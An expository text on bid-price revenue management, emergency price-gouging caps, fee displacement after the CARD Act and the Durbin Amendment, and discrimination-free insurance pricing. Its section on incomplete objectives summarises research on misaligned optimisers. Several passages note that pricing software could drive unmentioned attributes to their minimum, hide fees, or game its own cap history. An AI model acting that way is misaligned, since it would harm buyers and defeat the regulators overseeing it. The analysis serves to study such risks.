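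In Talluri and van Ryzin's relaxed problem, the airline may oversell a leg, but it pays the leg's bid price for each oversold seat and receives that price for each empty one. Accepting one request no longer prevents the airline from accepting another, so it can judge each request separately and accept it if the fare exceeds the sum of the bid prices on the legs it uses. For any bid prices, the relaxed revenue is an upper bound on the revenue the airline could expect with the real seat limits. The best bid prices minimize this bound. At those prices, expected bookings exactly fill each leg that has a positive bid price.

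Bid prices match sales to capacity only on average, so on a busy day an airline that relied on them alone would sell more seats than it has. The real booking rule therefore uses bid prices to choose which requests to accept, but keeps a hard constraint and refuses any request for a leg with no seats left.

*Using Lagrangian Relaxation to Compute Capacity-Dependent Bid Prices in Network Revenue Management* (Topaloglu, 2009) relaxes the constraints that link flight legs. A booking that uses two legs must be accepted on both or rejected on both. The method replaces this requirement with a multiplier on differences between the two decisions, so the software can solve each leg separately. For two legs with 100 seats each, it then considers 101 possible seat counts per leg instead of 10,201 pairs. The resulting bid prices depend on how many seats remain.

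The choice of which limits to relax makes a large difference. *Latency-Aware Bid Acceptance under Operational Feasibility* (2026) applies the method to trucking companies choosing which loads to carry. It relaxes only the rule that two trucks can't take the same load, and keeps each truck's own schedule intact. In one test case, its upper bound on earnings was 20.7% tighter than the bound from a cruder relaxation that also ignored each truck's location and the order of its trips.

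When choices are discrete, even the best multipliers can leave a difference, called the duality gap, between the bound and the best achievable result. For example, a flight has three seats left. A couple will pay $500 for two of them, and a family will pay $600 for all three. The airline can earn at most $600, by taking the family. But the lowest bound any bid price gives is $700, at $200 per seat, as if the airline could seat the couple and a third of the family, so the gap is $100. The gap also leads to bad decisions, because the couple will pay $250 a seat and the family only $200. Any single bid price low enough for the family is also low enough for the couple, and if the couple ask first, the family no longer fits. Fisher notes that some multiplier closes the gap for many particular problems, but nothing guarantees it.

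Bid prices that depend on the number of seats left can solve the family's problem. With a bid price of $600 on the third seat and zero on the other two, the airline turns the couple away. But an example from Talluri and van Ryzin shows that this doesn't always work. Two connecting legs have one seat each, and two booking periods remain. In the first period, a $500 through passenger asks with probability 0.4, and a $250 local passenger asks on each leg with probability 0.3. In the second, a $500 through passenger asks with probability 0.8, and nobody else asks. Keeping both seats for the second period is worth $400 on average, and keeping only one is worth nothing. In the first period, the airline should therefore refuse the locals and accept the through passenger. This would require a bid price above $250 on each leg and a sum of no more than $500, which is impossible. The best bid prices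 earn $400 on average, compared with $440 for the best policy.

This shortfall matters less on large planes. Talluri and van Ryzin prove that, with the right bid prices, the proportion of revenue lost shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the network's scale. If demand and seats both grow a hundredfold, the guaranteed limit on that proportion falls to a tenth of its previous value.

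### When demand shifts

Bid prices are popular partly because they are quick to use. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (Eren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a request comes in, the software only has to look up the current values and add them. But those values come from an earlier calculation, and demand may have changed since.

If requests from A to B drop from 70 to 20, that leg will have empty seats and its bid price should fall to zero. The $250 through fare is now worth accepting, because it displaces only a $150 passenger from B to C. An airline still using the old prices would refuse it and lose $100. If requests rise to 150 instead, the A-to-B bid price should be $200. At the old bid price of $150, the airline would sell a seat for $160 that someone else would have bought for $200.

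Recalculating with the current seat count corrects for chance, but doing it often doesn't necessarily slow the growth of losses. For airlines that accept or reject requests, Bumpensanti and Wang (2018), in *A Re-solving Heuristic with Uniformly Bounded Loss for Network Revenue Management*, find that frequently re-solving the linear programme generally leaves the loss growing at the same rate as never re-solving it. Their method re-solves at a few selected times and applies thresholds to the acceptance probabilities, which keeps the loss below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of seats or the length of the booking period. Re-solving may also be too slow. *Certified-Gap Dual-Price Policies for Real-Time Truckload Bid Acceptance with Relocating, Clock-Constrained Resources* (2026) does not re-solve for every request because its trucking problem requires answers within microseconds.

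None of this helps if the forecast is wrong. In 2020, a vice president at KLM said that old booking patterns had become irrelevant and the training data for the airline's machine-learning systems was no longer valid, according to INFORMS's *Airline response to COVID-19* (2021). Many airlines went back to forecasting by hand. United Airlines describes an early phase when so many seats were empty that the advice was to "turn off" the forecasts. Amadeus' *Rethinking airline revenue management forecasting* describes freezing the booking history at pre-pandemic data, so that the shutdown would not distort later forecasts, and having analysts make the corrections.

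A wrong forecast can also reinforce itself. If it is too low, the airline sets low bid prices, sells seats cheaply and early, and has none left for late customers who would have paid more. The records contain few expensive bookings, so the next forecast is lower still. Eren and colleagues, who work at the pricing-software company PROS, simulated bid prices optimised for a demand model that was wrong. Those prices lost more revenue the further the model was from true demand. Their method, which estimates bid prices from past bookings without a forecast, stayed within 1% of the theoretical best in a wide range of settings.

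In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) found that separate departments at a large US airline supplied the inputs to a pricing rule of thumb, and that the airline did not price like a single decision-maker. A shadow price calculated from one department's inputs measures the value of a seat only if the other departments' inputs are right.

### Seats and legal limits

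In the linear programme, the 100 seats and the 40 through passengers are both constraints with multipliers, and the software handles them the same way. Leaving out the seat constraint has different consequences from leaving out the passenger constraint.

Without the seat limit, the airline would sell tickets that it can't honour. Airlines do deliberately sell more tickets than seats because some passengers don't turn up, and Talluri and van Ryzin allow for this by adding an "overbooking pad" to the capacity. The airline therefore partly chooses the limit in the software, but the number of seats in the cabin is fixed. If the pad is too large, more passengers turn up at the gate than the plane can seat.

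Without the obligation, the software sells 30 through tickets, both legs leave full, and revenue is $500 higher, so nothing in the sales figures looks wrong. The limit holds only if someone counts the through passengers and has the power to act on a shortfall.

Some legal limits would be harder to check than the number of passengers, which an inspector can count at the gate. In June 2026 the head of Airlines for America, the US airlines' trade group, told a congressional hearing that the group would support a ban on surveillance pricing, according to *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Maharishi, 2026). The group insists that no airline does it. A fare based on someone's personal data can look the same as any other fare, so enforcing such a ban would require access to the data and software behind the price.

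## Emergency price caps in automated pricing

An emergency price cap is easier to check than a ban on surveillance pricing, because an inspector can compare prices before and after a disaster. According to the Los Angeles County Department of Consumer and Business Affairs' *Report on Extending Price Gouging Protections* (2026), 39 US states have specific rules against price gouging. Most states that set a percentage limit prices to 10% to 15% above the earlier price. Hawaii allows no increase, while Florida and Texas set no figure and let prosecutors and courts judge what is excessive. Section 396 of California's Penal Code sets a figure, but its conditions make it much harder to program than a single number.

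### Section 396

California's cap starts when the president, the governor or a local official declares an emergency. Under the statute, as published by FindLaw, a seller may then charge no more than 10% above its own price immediately before the declaration. The cap covers food, fuel, medical supplies, building materials, lodging and emergency supplies, including flashlights and batteries. It lasts 30 days, or 180 days for repair and cleanup work, unless officials extend it. A breach is a misdemeanour, with up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $10,000. Civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation can also apply, according to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*.

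A seller may raise a price by more than 10% if it can prove that higher costs caused the increase. The new price must then be no more than 10% above the sum of the new cost and the seller's customary markup. For example, if a shop buys plywood at $20 a sheet and sells it at $30, the ordinary cap is $33. If the supplier then raises its price to $28, the cap becomes 1.1 × (28 + 10) = $41.80 if the customary markup is $10 a sheet, or 1.1 × (28 × 1.5) = $46.20 if it is 50%. The statute doesn't specify which reading is right. The law firm Proskauer notes that the test may be easy for sellers with set markups. An optimiser that changes its margin every day may not have a customary markup.

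For rented homes, the reference is the last rent paid or advertised in the year before the emergency. If nobody rented or advertised the home in that year, the reference is 160% of the "fair market rent" that the US housing department estimates for the area. The California Attorney General treats 160% as the ceiling, although a programmer could read the text as allowing another 10% on top. The landlord can't charge more for a shorter lease or when an insurance company is paying. The landlord also can't accept a higher offer from a tenant, and the Attorney General's office warned in January 2025 that rents raised through bidding wars are unlawful.

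### What software needs to obey it

A program that applies section 396 as a hard constraint needs five things, and it can go wrong at each.

1. It needs a feed of declarations by place and date. The state's emergency office, in Cal OES's *Price Gouging*, lists current protections by county, disaster and expiry date, but sellers have to ask each city or county about local declarations. The law also reaches beyond the declared area. If a fire in San Diego County sends people to hotels in Imperial County, those hotels may not raise their rates by more than 10% to exploit the demand. A program that looks up only the hotel's own county will miss this.

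2. It needs a stored reference price for every item. The declaration can set an earlier date for the comparison, so the program has to keep a price history. It also has to keep the original reference when officials renew the cap. If it took a new reference at each monthly renewal, the cap could rise by 10% each time and would more than triple after twelve renewals.

3. It needs separate rules for new items and discounts. A seller may charge up to 50% above cost for something it didn't sell before, and may use the normal price as the reference for something that was on sale. In one Los Angeles case, an online shop raised an air purifier from a sale price of $144.99 to $259.99. The regular price was $179.99, so the cap was $197.99. A program that stored only the last price would have set it at $159.49.

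4. It needs evidence of costs. The seller has to prove the increase, so the safest design holds the price at the 10% cap until someone attaches a supplier's invoice. A forecast that costs will rise isn't enough.

5. It needs an expiry date for each kind of product. A 30-day timer would have released Los Angeles rents in February 2025, but officials kept extending that cap until the end of May 2026. They had already ended the one on hotels in March, as LAist reported in *LA County to end ban on rent gouging* (2026).

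Developers also have to update the code when the statute changes. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1365* (2026), the governor signed an amendment on 30 September 2026 that will probably take effect in January 2027. It extends the rent cap to leases of any length. The California Apartment Association reported that landlords had offered 366-day leases to escape the earlier one-year limit. If an owner starts offering a home by the day, the reference rent becomes one-thirtieth of the monthly figure. Repairs that a landlord starts after the disaster no longer justify a higher rent. The amendment also rearranges the cost exception so that the markup test appears only under labour and materials. A shop passing on a supplier's increase may therefore no longer have to meet that test, in which case software written for the old text would set the cap too low.

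The amendment doesn't mention algorithms, but Los Angeles County's supervisors asked for advice on limiting software that sets or raises rents. The county's consumer department gave that advice in its *Report Back on Combating Los Angeles County's Price Gouging Crisis* (2025). In 2026 the department warned that such software might speed up rent increases after a disaster.

### Rents after the Los Angeles fires

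The governor declared an emergency on 7 January 2025, the day the fires began. The average rent in the Los Angeles area rose by 20% over the next two weeks, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited by Grist. The typical landlord may have raised the rent by less, because an influx of expensive houses would also raise the average. The Apartment Association of Greater Los Angeles, a landlord group, points out in its rebuttal, *Debunking the Myth*, that two-bedroom rents in one Pacific Palisades postcode fell by 4% between December and February. The Rent Brigade, a tenants' group, nevertheless found thousands of listings that appeared to break the cap.

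| Suspected breaches and enforcement | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings the Rent Brigade considered likely breaches, by January 2026 | 18,360 |
| Gouging complaints to the county in 2025, for all goods and services | 1,885 |
| County letters ordering recipients to stop | over 2,000 |
| Cases the county referred to prosecutors | 261 |
| Criminal cases over rents | 10, against 13 people |
| Fines imposed by the county | 0 |

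The last two figures come from a Rent Brigade report described in LAist's *After the fires, LA passed new laws against rent gouging*. In one state case, an estate agent raised the rent on a house by 38% after a couple who had lost their home applied for it. The agent's sentence for false advertising included probation, community service and a $20,000 payment to a relief fund, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Sentence Against Southern California Real Estate Agent* (2026).

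If all ten cases cost $20,000 each, the average would be about $11 per suspect listing. One owner in Agoura Hills advertised a house for $10,000 a month, up from an earlier listing of $6,000 and $3,400 above the $6,600 cap. The $11 figure is rough, since the listings are only suspected breaches and most people would pay far more than $20,000 to avoid jail. But an optimiser that counts only expected fines would put almost no weight on this cap.

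Refunds deter overcharging less than their size suggests. A refund only returns the overcharge, so a landlord who might escape detection still expects to gain. The county obtained a refund of $103,891 and the city one of $131,079, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Public Report Re* (2026).

The Los Angeles County Department of Consumer and Business Affairs found that its letters to landlords were among its most effective tools, partly because many recipients hadn't known about the restrictions. A hard cap in listing software could have stopped these landlords from advertising unlawful rents.

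### Marketplaces and Airbnb's pricing tool

Airbnb added a check of this kind, which showed an error message to hosts in Los Angeles and Ventura counties who tried to raise a price by more than 10%, as Skift's *Airbnb Cracks Down on Price Gouging During L.A. Fires* describes. The state's Attorney General praised the company for adding it. But Airbnb also offers Smart Pricing, which adjusts a host's price automatically as demand changes. The city of Los Angeles sued Airbnb in July 2025, alleging that prices rose by more than 10% at 2,000 or more properties between 7 and 17 January. According to Stempel (2025), the city said this happened before Airbnb switched Smart Pricing off in the two counties.

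Airbnb disputes the allegations and argues that hosts set the prices. The city contends that Airbnb sets them when Smart Pricing is on. The Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto's Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging* (2026) reports that a court let the case proceed in June 2026 and puts the number of properties at 2,600 or more. The court hasn't yet decided whether Airbnb broke the law. If the allegations are true, the failure was in the first of the five steps, because the cap applied as soon as the governor declared the emergency and the tool needed to receive that information within minutes.

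At $2,500 for each of 2,600 properties, the civil penalty would be $6.5 million, though the court could count each booking as a separate violation. Airbnb's 2024 revenue was $11.1 billion, according to *LA City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Files Lawsuit Against Airbnb* (2025). The city also wants refunds and an order against further breaches, which may matter more than the penalty to a company of this size.

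A marketplace can also remove unlawful offers after they appear. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have required housing platforms to remove such offers when law enforcement notified them, according to CalMatters. Removal is slower than an error message, so some customers may pay the unlawful price first. Marketplaces can face claims even in states without a gouging statute. In 2024, Washington's Supreme Court held in a case against Amazon over pandemic prices that gouging in a disaster can violate the state's general consumer protection law.

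### Uber's formula

A limit of 10% above the last price works badly for taxi rides, whose price may triple between noon and midnight. New York's law instead forbids "unconscionably excessive" prices during an abnormal disruption of the market, a standard that software can't compute. In July 2014 Uber and the state's Attorney General agreed on a formula. During a disruption, Uber would stay within its normal range of prices for the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days, as City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* reports. The agreement ran for three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*, and Uber also promised a national policy.

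Uber's prices are multiples of a base fare. On the natural reading of the rule, the software finds the highest multiple on each of the 60 days, discards the top three and uses the fourth as the cap. If the four highest daily multiples were 9, 4.5, 3.9 and 2.8, the cap would be 2.8. VentureBeat's *Under legal pressure Uber moves to cap its prices during emergencies* describes the national version slightly differently, as keeping prices below those of the three most expensive non-emergency days in the previous two months.

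Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies* reports that Uber capped prices at 2.8 times the normal rate when winter storm Juno reached New York in January 2015, though they could reach nine times the normal rate on other nights. Digital Trends reported that the caps in a later blizzard were 3.5 times the normal rate for UberX, the cheaper service, and 2.8 times for Uber Black, and were to last until the mayor declared the snow emergency over.

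This is a hard constraint, but a much looser one than California's, since a fare at 2.8 times the base is 180% above it. The limit also depends on the seller's own past prices. Discarding three days keeps a single night of unusually high fares from raising the cap, but an optimiser that planned far enough ahead could raise it by charging more on four ordinary days. There is no sign that Uber did this. A cap based on prices charged before any storm was forecast would be harder to manipulate.

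### Whether caps worsen shortages

The usual economic objection to gouging laws is that higher prices discourage people from buying more than they need and give sellers a reason to bring supplies to where they are scarce. A shop can deal with hoarding by limiting each customer to two packs of batteries, but that doesn't bring in more batteries.

Housing in Los Angeles gives some support to the supply argument. For homes without a recent rent, the law effectively limited rents to $9,554 a month, below pre-fire rents for large houses in rich areas, according to The Real Deal's *Newsom waives rental price caps in affluent areas around LA* (2025). The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Unlawful business practices* (2026) reports that many landlords kept homes empty to avoid renting at the capped price. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-17-25* (2025), the state accepted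 that the cap must not discourage owners from offering housing and suspended it for some large houses in expensive postcodes. The county later raised the 160% limit to 200%. None of these sources measures how many homes the cap kept empty.

The cost exception partly answers the objection. A shop that pays more to truck in plywood can recover the cost, so the cap needn't stop the delivery. But the owner of an empty house may want a higher rent just for putting up with tenants, and would have no invoice to justify it.

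Defenders of the laws reply that exploiting neighbours in a crisis is wrong even if it increases supply. They also argue that the standard theory assumes more competition than many markets have. The Los Angeles County Department of Consumer and Business Affairs cites Houston, where well-paid construction workers and homeowners with federal aid outbid displaced renters after Hurricane Harvey, so homes went to people who could pay, not necessarily to those who needed them most. The department also acknowledges that price controls may have slowed recovery, citing a 2023 study of rebuilding in Virginia and Maryland after Hurricane Sandy.

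By late 2025, Los Angeles County had about 6% more rental listings than a year earlier, and the typical rent was only 2.1% higher. These figures are evidence against a severe countywide shortage, but there was no similar county without a cap for comparison. So many listings appeared to break the cap that it is also unclear how much it limited rents in practice.

If higher prices bring in much more supply, a rising penalty has an advantage over a hard cap because it lets prices rise somewhat while making extreme increases unprofitable. If they bring in little, the extra money mostly passes from displaced people to sellers, and a hard cap has less of a downside. An individual seller in California can't choose a rising penalty, because an unjustified increase of 11% is already a crime. Officials have more freedom, since section 396 lets them authorise larger increases when they extend a cap.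 Los Angeles County used this power to set its 200% limit, which let owners charge more without having software weigh a breach against a fine.

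## Capped prices and the charges that replace them

Displacement is the shift of profit-seeking from a limited quantity, such as a headline price, to an unlimited one, such as fees or quality. The $4.40 handling fee added to the capped $6.60 battery price is an example. If buyers see the fee before they decide, sales depend only on the total, so the shop's most profitable total is still $11. Every sale complies with the hard constraint, but buyers pay as much as they would without it.

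If buyers overlook part of the fee, they can end up worse off than with no cap. If they count only half of it when deciding whether to buy, the shop's most profitable fee on top of the capped price of $6.60 is $11.10, for a total of $17.70. The shop could have profited from such a fee before the emergency too, so the cap isn't the underlying cause. But a shop that has never charged a fee has more reason to add one once the cap binds.

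### What an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for shared resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The person can't list everything that matters, so they give a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The machine then raises its score step by step until it can't raise it further.

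If this process settles, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, and score higher. In the paper's example, a content recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, which count equally. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so the best mix is 5 of each, a total of 20. If none can fall below zero, a system scored only on revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1.

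A minimum may be tolerable, but the main theorem shows that if an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough, the machine eventually pushes the person's well-being to or below any given level, however low. This holds for every incomplete objective if, loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in every attribute are enough, given some technical conditions. The harm therefore depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Buyers who notice the whole handling fee keep it to $4.40 by buying less, while buyers who overlook it resist it less. Adding a price cap protects one more thing that buyers value, but the argument still applies to whatever the owner leaves out, such as fees or battery life.

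One remedy in the paper is to let the machine raise its score only in ways that leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. The shop would have to freeze fees, pack sizes and refund terms at their levels before the emergency. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown.

They also consider revising the objective at regular intervals. If the machine might destroy resources for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing, the person can gain by having it pursue whatever currently gives the most value per unit of resource, as long as it moves slowly compared with the revisions. Combining the two remedies can lead to the best achievable state. At each step, the person chooses a new pair of attributes, and the machine trades the most valuable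 against the least valuable while everything else stays fixed. Few regulators could make revisions often enough, since a yearly review of fees is very slow compared with software that changes prices every minute.

### Credit-card fees after the CARD Act

Two American laws from the same period capped bank charges, and banks responded differently to each. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009, or CARD Act, restricted fees on consumer credit cards. From February 2010, a bank could charge customers for exceeding their credit limit only if they had opted in. From August 2010, a late fee generally couldn't exceed $25, or $35 if the customer had also paid late in the previous six months.

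The law didn't cover small-business cards, which the same banks issue in much the same way. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues used those cards as a comparison group in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, with monthly data on 160 million accounts at eight large banks. Fees and interest on consumer and small-business cards had moved in parallel before the law, so the researchers attributed any later divergence to it.

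Fees fell by 1.6% of balances a year, or $11.9 billion across the US market. Customers with credit scores below 660 saved about $58 per account a year, and other customers saved about $8. Banks showed no sign of raising interest charges to compensate. The estimated offset was about zero, and the data ruled out an offset above 61% with 95% confidence. Credit limits showed no decline either. The head of JPMorgan said the law would cost the bank up to $750 million a year in profit, which is consistent with banks being unable to avoid the cap easily.

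The comparison would miss any increase that banks applied to both kinds of card, and two years of data can't show whether banks later invested less or left the market. The law also made it harder for banks to raise interest rates, the obvious substitute for the lost fees, because it required 45 days' notice of increases and restricted them on existing balances. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked separately at new accounts, where banks had more freedom, and could rule out an increase large enough to replace the lost fees in full.

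Banks did charge as much as the cap allowed. They seem to have given every customer a clean record in August 2010, so late fees dropped to $25, but by November $35 fees were more common. The same law required statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years. That disclosure saved customers at most $57 million a year, less than half a percent of what the fee limits saved.

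### Debit-card fees after the Durbin Amendment

When someone pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays an interchange fee to the customer's bank and generally passes the cost on to the shop. Under the Durbin Amendment, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms, the Federal Reserve capped this fee from October 2011 for banks with at least $10 billion in assets. On an average purchase of $38, the fee fell from 43 cents to 24 cents. Senator Durbin expected shops to pass the savings on to customers.

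*Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets* (Mukharlyamov and Sarin, 2019) compares banks above the threshold with exempt ones. The large banks lost $5.5 billion a year and recouped 42% of it by charging more for checking accounts. The share of basic accounts with no monthly fee fell from 61% to 28%, and the average monthly fee rose from $3.07 to $5.92. The paper also compares petrol stations in areas where the cap saved retailers a lot with stations in similar areas where it saved them little. The stations passed on at most 28% of their savings to customers.

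| Who gains or loses ($ billion a year) | From interchange fees | From account fees | From retail prices | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | −5.5 | +2.3 | none | −3.2 |
| Shops | +5.5 | none | −1.5 | +4.0 |
| Customers | none | −2.3 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

The figure for retail prices applies the upper limit from petrol stations to every kind of shop. If petrol stations are typical, consumers lost at least $0.8 billion.

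The Federal Reserve economists Manuszak and Wozniak (2017), in *The Impact of Price Controls in Two-sided Markets*, allowed for the possibility that exempt banks raised prices when their larger rivals did. They estimate that 65% of non-interest checking accounts at the capped banks would have been free without the cap, compared with 30% with it. The balance a customer needed to avoid the monthly fee rose by more than $400. Exempt banks facing full competition from capped ones also cut free accounts, by about 15 percentage points, so comparing large and small banks understates the effect. Estimates of how much revenue the banks recovered also vary. Sarin (2018), in *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation*, gives nearly 60%, from an earlier stage of the same research, while Agarwal and colleagues cite another study's estimate of about 30%.

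According to Sarin, before raising account fees, Bank of America and several other banks proposed charging customers $5 for each month in which they made a debit card purchase. Customers were outraged, and the banks dropped the plan. The higher account fees that followed were paid mainly by people with too little money to meet the minimum balance. The cap also raised some of the fees it was meant to limit. On small purchases, where interchange had been below 21 cents, the card networks raised it to the cap, and the film-rental company Redbox raised its prices by 20%.

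Banks could also avoid the cap through credit cards, whose interchange fees were not capped. In the published version of *Price regulation in two-sided markets*, Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2025) conclude that faster adoption of credit cards probably reduced merchants' savings and may have eliminated them. A cap that also covered credit cards would prevent this. In Wang's (2025) model in *Regulating Competing Payment Networks*, uniform caps on merchant fees raise welfare by $31 billion a year, partly because people use credit cards less.

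### Why the two caps had different effects

Agarwal and colleagues argue that capping a charge lowers the total only if competition is weak and buyers at least partly overlook the charge. Suppose the shop selling batteries has no price cap but adds a $2 fee that no buyer notices. Each sale brings in an extra $2, so the shop lowers the visible price from $11 to $10 to sell more, and buyers pay $12 in all. If the law bans the fee, the visible price goes back to $11. Buyers save $1 of the $2 fee, so the offset is 50%.

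Under perfect competition, the offset would be 100%, because rival shops would already have cut their visible prices by the full $2 to win customers. If buyers had noticed the fee, the total would have been $11 with or without the ban.

On this account, credit-card customers compared interest rates and ignored late fees, so banks had little to gain by raising rates when the fees fell. Mukharlyamov and Sarin explain the debit-card result by banks' need to attract both shops and customers. Banks charged shops high fees and used the money to offer customers free accounts. Once banks earned less from each card, they found free accounts harder to justify.

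Differences in how noticeable the capped charges were can't explain the contrast by themselves. Cardholders are even less likely to notice an interchange fee than a late fee, because few of them know what a shop's bank pays. By the battery arithmetic, losing either kind of revenue should have raised the visible price enough to recover about half of the loss. The 42% offset for debit cards is close to that, so the credit-card result is the surprising one. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the credit-card data rule out an offset above 61% but not one of 42%.

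A simpler difference is who paid the capped charge. The CARD Act limited fees that customers paid, so they kept the savings unless the bank raised other charges. The Durbin Amendment limited a fee that shops paid, so customers could gain only if shops cut prices by more than banks raised account fees.

### Ticket fees and the advertised total

A seller can make a fee less noticeable by showing it late. The ticket-resale site StubHub tested this in a randomised experiment on several million users. Some saw the full price from the start, while others saw the mandatory fees only near the end of the purchase. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) found that users who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy.

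StubHub users who saw fees only at checkout also bought better tickets than those who saw them early. This difference in quality accounted for at least 28% of the revenue that StubHub lost by showing fees early. Blake and colleagues found the effect even among experienced users and after a first purchase. One reason is that hidden fees make tickets hard to compare. An optimiser that controlled the checkout page and maximised revenue could learn to hide fees by trial and error, without being instructed to.

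The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, has since restricted the practice for live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), which took effect on 12 May 2025, requires sellers to advertise a total price that includes all mandatory fees. The original proposal covered every industry, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Issues FAQs on Fees Rule* (2025). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025) notes that penalties can exceed $53,000 per violation.

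The rule governs which price sellers advertise but not how high it is. FTC guidance quoted in TicketNews' *FTC Clarifies Impending “All-In” Pricing Rules With FAQ* (2025) says the rule doesn't prohibit "any type or amount of fee". If the rule applied to batteries, the shop could still charge $11 but would have to advertise that price. Sellers can also decide how to list optional fees, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Announces Final Junk Fees Rule*. A hotel could therefore drop its mandatory resort fee and start charging for early check-in.

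### What decides whether a cap is displaced

A seller can use a substitute charge to restore the old total, but can profitably exceed that total only if some buyers overlook the charge. Buyers who notice a charge may also react in ways that the demand formula doesn't include. Bank customers rejected a $5 debit-card fee but tolerated account fees that rose by an average of $2.85 a month.

Stronger competition makes firms more likely to respond to a cap by raising other charges, because a firm with no spare profit has to recover the lost revenue or stop selling. This displacement is also less objectionable in a competitive market. If some customers pay hidden fees and others avoid them, the first group has been subsidizing the second group's low prices, so capping the fees shares costs more fairly even if the average customer saves nothing.

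The owner of an optimiser has little control over competition or over what buyers notice, but can choose what to limit. If p is the shelf price and f is the fee, then under the constraint

p + f ≤ 6.60

the battery shop can't charge more than $6.60 in all, even if buyers overlook the fee entirely. The sum has to include every charge that a buyer can't realistically avoid, whatever the seller calls it. It also has to refer to a fixed product, because a shop that cuts a pack from four batteries to three without changing the price has raised the price per battery by a third.

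## Insurance limits on sex-based prices and loyalty penalties

The constraint p + f ≤ 6.60 is an outcome limit, a rule about the prices the software sets, whatever data it uses. Lawmakers can also set an input limit, a rule about which data the software may use. Insurance has examples of both. The European Union stopped insurers from pricing by sex, and the United Kingdom stopped them from charging existing customers more than equivalent new ones.

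An input limit is usually easier to program. The owner deletes a column from the data, and the software can't use that column, however profitable doing so would be. But the remaining columns often contain much of the same information.

### The Test-Achats ruling

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to ignore sex when calculating premiums and benefits. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' case summary, *CJEU* (2011), member states could still allow differences if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor. The European Commission (2011) notes that every member state allowed such differences for life insurance.

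The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of the exemption. On 1 March 2011 the EU Court of Justice ruled the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court reasoned that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits any discrimination based on sex, and that the directive had applied this principle to goods and services.

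Lawyers expected premiums to move towards the average. CMS's *Insurance* predicted that women drivers would pay more, because insurers could no longer reward their better accident record, and that men would receive smaller annuities. *Injustice by Generalization* describes customers rushing to sign cheaper contracts in the autumn of 2012 and argues that the industry welcomed the chance to adjust its premiums. The rush shows that customers expected higher prices but doesn't measure the actual increase.

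According to vLex, the Commission's guidelines explain that men and women could still pay different premiums under the ban because premiums would continue to reflect other risk factors.

### How a model infers the missing variable

Suppose men cost a motor insurer $1,000 a year on average and women cost $600. The insurer covers equal numbers of vans and cars. Men drive 90% of the vans and 40% of the cars, and the type of vehicle doesn't affect the cost. The insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

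If the insurer deletes sex and knows nothing else about its customers, everyone pays $860, because 65% of the drivers are men. But if the model includes the type of vehicle, it charges

vans: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 600 = $960

cars: 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 600 = $760

The model was never given anyone's sex, but men now pay $898 on average and women $789. This $109 difference is just over a quarter of the $400 difference before the ban. A woman who drives a van pays $360 more than she is expected to cost, because most other van drivers are men.

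This is proxy discrimination, or indirect discrimination, in which a permitted variable stands in for a forbidden one. It can happen without intent, because an insurer gains from predicting costs accurately and its software will use whatever improves the prediction. The more data the software has, the closer it can get to the old sex-based prices. If occupation, address and vehicle together sorted drivers into one group that was 99% men and another that was 1% men, the groups would pay $996 and $604.

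Deleting the type of vehicle as well would solve the problem in this example. In reality, vans might also cost more to insure because they are heavier or cover more miles, and the insurer would want to charge for that.

### The discrimination-free price

In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022), Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich proposed a way to separate the two effects. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits them with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination.

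*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) restates their method. Write x for the permitted information about a customer, such as the vehicle, and d for the customer's sex. Let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of a customer with that information and sex. A model that ignores sex in effect charges

Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x), summed over both sexes

Here P(d | x) is the share of each sex among customers with the same permitted information. It is 90% men for vans and 40% for cars, which is how sex gets back into the price. The discrimination-free price replaces it with shares that are the same for every customer:

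Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

The natural choice for P* is the share of each sex among all customers. Van and car drivers then both pay 0.65 × 1,000 + 0.35 × 600 = $860. If vans cost $100 more to insure regardless of the driver's sex, van drivers would pay $960 and car drivers $860, so the price would still reflect the real difference in risk.

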